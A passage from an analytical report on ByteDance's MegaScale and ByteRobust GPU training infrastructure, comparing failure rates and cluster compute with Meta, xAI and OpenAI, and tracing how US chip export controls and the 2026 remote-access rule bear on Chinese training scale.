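| ByteRobust, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | one month | 125 | 0.4 | somewhat lower |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 0.5 | over 90% |
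| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | not stated | 678 | 0.3 | 95–97% |

The rates are approximate because they assume four weeks for MegaScale and eight GPUs per server for Meta's later job, and because ByteRobust's counts include restarts for planned code changes. All are far below the rate for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. Its training on 992 GPUs was interrupted over 40 times in two weeks, or about three times per 1,000 GPUs per day, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

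Meta published more detail about Llama 3's interruptions than ByteDance did about MegaScale's. Of the 466 Llama 3 interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were not. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta reported that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unplanned interruptions, but the counts in its paper give 64%. The figures differ because the paper lists the 148 interruptions attributed to faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419, when they are 35.3%.

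The gap between ByteDance's 90% and 97% doesn't measure how much better ByteRobust is than MegaScale, because the two runs used different models, code and generations of GPU. "Over 90%" is a lower bound, while 97% is the highest level at which the cumulative figure settled before slipping late in training. ByteRobust's three-month job also had only about half as many interruptions per day as MegaScale's run. A 3% loss over three months is about 65 hours, or 22 minutes per interruption, not much less than the 25 minutes estimated for MegaScale. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fewer interruptions rather than faster repairs.

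Direct tests are better evidence that particular parts of ByteRobust are faster. On 16,384 GPUs, restarting a job after a code change took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds when the job went back through the scheduler. Saving a checkpoint after every step reduced MFU by less than 1% with ByteRobust, but by more than half with Megatron-LM's standard method, which makes the GPUs wait.

ByteDance's account of its training run is good evidence that training on more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks was possible, and of what went wrong. Meta and Amazon met many of the same problems, which makes ByteDance's case reports more credible. But ByteDance chose which run to describe and didn't publish its fault log, so the run may have gone better than most. Lin and colleagues' broader study of slow machines at ByteDance can't show whether it did, because they excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15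 times. After this and other exclusions, their analysis covered 38.2% of jobs and 56.4% of GPU-hours.

### Why restarting everything fails at 100,000 GPUs

MegaScale stops every GPU when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues found that this approach works on 32,000 GPUs but not on 100,000, where they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 minutes. If a restart takes the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes would go into training, or 44%. Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Setting up communication took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

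Their solution is to restart only the copy of the model that contains the fault, while the other copies continue without it. When the repaired copy is ready, it fetches the current parameters from GPUs in the other copies and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. This cuts the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time to 80%. The drawback is that the amount of data per step varies. In tests on 256 GPUs this didn't significantly affect the final model, but Meta had to extrapolate from those tests to the full cluster.

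MegaScale's run had only three or four interruptions a day, so losing 25 minutes to each was tolerable. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes, there would be 80 a day, and at 25 minutes each, one day's repairs would take 33 hours.

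## Chip records and rival clusters: what MegaScale says about Chinese training scale

ByteDance was training on more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs after the United States first restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022. MegaScale uses FlashAttention-2, which came out in July 2023, so the benchmark must have run at least nine months after the controls began. Whether this suggests the controls were ineffective depends on which chips ByteDance used, what the rules allowed, and how large its rivals' clusters were.

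### A100s or A800s?

Jiang and colleagues write that in September 2023 ByteDance's largest production cluster for language models had more than 10,000 Ampere GPUs, and that the company was building large clusters of Hopper GPUs. They don't say where the Ampere cluster was, when ByteDance bought the chips, or which Ampere chips it used. The chips could be A100s, which the October 2022 controls covered, or A800s, which Nvidia made for China to comply with those controls.

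The speed table can't show whether the GPUs were A100s or A800s. Dividing a row's total throughput by the number of GPUs and by the MFU gives a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, which is the same for both chips. They differ in the links between GPUs in the same server, which carry 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 and 400 on the A800.

The slower links would barely affect the results. To process one sequence through one layer, each of the eight GPUs sharing that layer has to receive about 44 megabytes four times. By a rough calculation, this takes 0.6 milliseconds on an A100 and 0.9 on an A800. The whole layer takes about 16.5 milliseconds per sequence (the 6.34-second step divided by 32 sequences and 12 layers). The A800 would therefore be about 2% slower, which would lower MFU by about one point, even if MegaScale overlapped none of these transfers with computation.

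ByteDance could have acquired either chip legally. It could have bought A100s before the export controls, or installed them outside China until October 2023. Nvidia could also sell A800s in China until that month.

### What ByteDance could buy and rent

An October 2022 rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to export a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed. The A800 had the A100's arithmetic speed but stayed under the link limit, so ByteDance could buy it without a license. The same was true of the H800, the equivalent version of the H100.

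A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test with total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, as did some slower ones. The A100 and A800 both have a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the H800's is about three times as high. The rule also applied to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, so ByteDance could no longer buy these chips for its own data centers abroad.

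It could still buy chips that Nvidia designed to fit the new limits, such as the H20 and the L20. The H20 has a 16-bit peak of 148 trillion FLOP per second, less than half the A100's, so it would take about 25,900 H20s to match the peak of 12,288 A100s. But the H20 has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, but it didn't begin granting licenses until August. The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

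The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened a way to buy the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. BIS would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

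The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that these included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If all 879,000 were as fast as the H200, their combined peak speed would be more than 200 times that of MegaScale's benchmark cluster. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". The records therefore don't show how many chips arrived.

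### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Throughout these changes, ByteDance could rent chips that it couldn't buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the controls therefore didn't stop data centers from serving customers in countries where the chips couldn't go without a license.

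ByteDance seems to have used this option heavily. In *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다*, an article for the South Korean outlet iNews24, Hwang Se-woong (2026) cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The article also cites Reuters on DayOne, a Singapore data center company that got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters inferred was ByteDance.

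The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or face "future export restrictions". Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, unless the recipient's parent company is American.

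The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. MegaScale's benchmark cluster would have a TPP of 61 million, five times the threshold, so a data center would now need a license to rent ByteDance an equivalent cluster.

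ByteDance also could not easily get around the limit by renting small clusters from several providers, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centers that are networked to work as a unit. Sites without such a network would stay under the threshold, but they would be of little use for a single training run like MegaScale's, in which every GPU has to exchange data at every step.

An exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies, may matter more to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on its recommender. But it could be difficult to tell recommender training from language model training, since ByteDance's AI clusters do both, according to Jiang and colleagues. A data center would have to know what its customer was running.

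### Comparison with US clusters

GPU counts understate the gap between ByteDance and its US rivals. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, which was only a third more GPUs than MegaScale's benchmark used but had 4.2 times the peak computing power.

| Cluster | GPUs | 16-bit peak, 10^18 FLOP per second | Relative to MegaScale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MegaScale benchmark | 12,288 A100s or A800s | 3.8 | 1 |
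| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | about 25,000 A100s | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| xAI, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 99 | 26 |
| ByteRobust, restart tests | 16,384 L20s | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| ByteRobust, production jobs | 9,600 Hopper GPUs | 1.4 to 9.5 | 0.4 to 2.5 |

The GPU counts come from the companies, except the one for GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that model's hardware, so the figure is a 2023 estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

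Meta's lead over ByteDance was smaller in useful computing than in peak computing. Meta reported about 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU on 16,384 H100s, an MFU of 41%. Its cluster therefore delivered 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, 3.1 times MegaScale's 2.1 × 10^18. ByteDance's MFU was higher partly because its chips were slower.

The total compute used in a training run also depends on how long the run lasts. If MegaScale's production run had kept up the benchmark's speed for four weeks, with 90% effective training time, it would have used about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta gives 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3 model, around eight times as much. ByteDance would have needed almost eight months to match that on the same cluster.

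### ByteDance's later clusters

ByteDance has since published less about its hardware. Its fault-tolerance system, ByteRobust, ran its production jobs on 9,600 Hopper GPUs, but Hopper chips vary widely in speed. The cluster's peak throughput would be less than half of MegaScale's if the chips were H20s, and about two and a half times MegaScale's if they were H800s. H800s seem more likely, because the H20 is a poor choice for training and ByteDance used H800s to test MegaScale-MoE. ByteRobust's restart tests used 16,384 GPUs, but these were L20s, and their combined peak was about half that of MegaScale's cluster.

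ByteScale ran on more than 12,000 GPUs, but Ge and colleagues withheld the exact number and type for business and confidentiality reasons. If they were H800s, the cluster's peak compute would be about three times MegaScale's. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* mentions xAI's 100,000-GPU cluster as an example of how far others had scaled, but ByteDance's papers describe no cluster of that size at the company. ByteDance may well have larger clusters than its papers describe, since a research paper covers only the machines its experiments needed.

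SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so the servers in MegaScale's benchmark would need about 10 megawatts, and 1.5 gigawatts is 150 times that. But the estimate covers chips with many different owners, and chips in separate data centers can't readily train one model together.

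### What the first controls left open

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. Huang isn't a neutral judge, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but MegaScale supports his claim in one respect. SemiAnalysis estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. ByteDance's cluster could have done that much arithmetic in about four months at the benchmark's speed and 90% effective training time. If the controls were meant in 2022 to keep Chinese companies from training models of that size, they hadn't succeeded by September 2023.

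The paper is much weaker evidence that chip controls can't work. The 2022 rule let Nvidia keep selling China the A800, which had the A100's full arithmetic speed but slower links, and those links would have slowed MegaScale by only about 2%. The rule also let ByteDance keep any A100s it already owned. MegaScale therefore shows that limiting link speed did little to slow this kind of training, but not how ByteDance would have coped without the A800. BIS evidently reached a similar view of the link limit, since it removed the limit in 2023.

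### A gap that opens later

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in January 2025 that export controls take time to work because companies keep using the chips they already have. On this view, a paper about a cluster from 2023 came too early to show much of their effect, which should appear when US companies move to newer chips in larger numbers.

The published clusters fit that pattern. GPT-4's cluster is estimated to have had twice the peak compute of MegaScale's. By the time of ByteRobust, xAI's cluster had at least ten times the peak compute of ByteDance's 9,600-GPU one, and about 70 times if ByteDance was using H20s.

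But controls aren't the only possible explanation. xAI's cluster was unusually large even by US standards, and US companies may have spent more. ByteDance's papers also leave out whatever computing power it was renting abroad, which made up much of what the controls failed to block. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which gives its purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions. The need for a new rule suggests that more than a few companies were doing this.

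The next few years may not provide a clean test either, because the January 2026 rule lets Chinese companies apply for H200s while the November rule restricts their access to chips abroad. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run finished models overseas. It has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or canceled after the November rule.

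### How far software can stretch scarce chips

Better software could in principle make up for having fewer chips. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese startup 01.AI, argued along these lines in 2024, saying his company had trained a competitive model on only 2,000 GPUs for about $3 million. The benefit of software can be estimated more precisely for MegaScale, which completed a training step 1.35 times as fast as Megatron-LM on the same hardware. To match that speed with Megatron-LM, ByteDance would have needed about 4,300 more GPUs, or more than that if Megatron-LM lost further efficiency on the larger cluster.

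That is a substantial saving, but it doesn't close a fourfold gap in peak computing power. ByteDance's further gains from efficiency are also limited, because even a perfect system, with an MFU of 100%, would be only 1.8 times as fast as MegaScale on the same chips.

Changes to the model have no such limit. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic per token, and other improvements can reduce the number of training tokens a model needs. These changes could matter more than MFU, but MegaScale's speed tests don't measure them.

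Companies with more chips can use the same methods. ByteDance built MegaScale on Nvidia's open-source code and published its techniques, and Nvidia's current software includes similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that AI companies use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to save money. If he is right, the company with more chips stays ahead. A technique that only ByteDance had could narrow the gap for a while, but most of those in the MegaScale paper were already public or became public when it was published.
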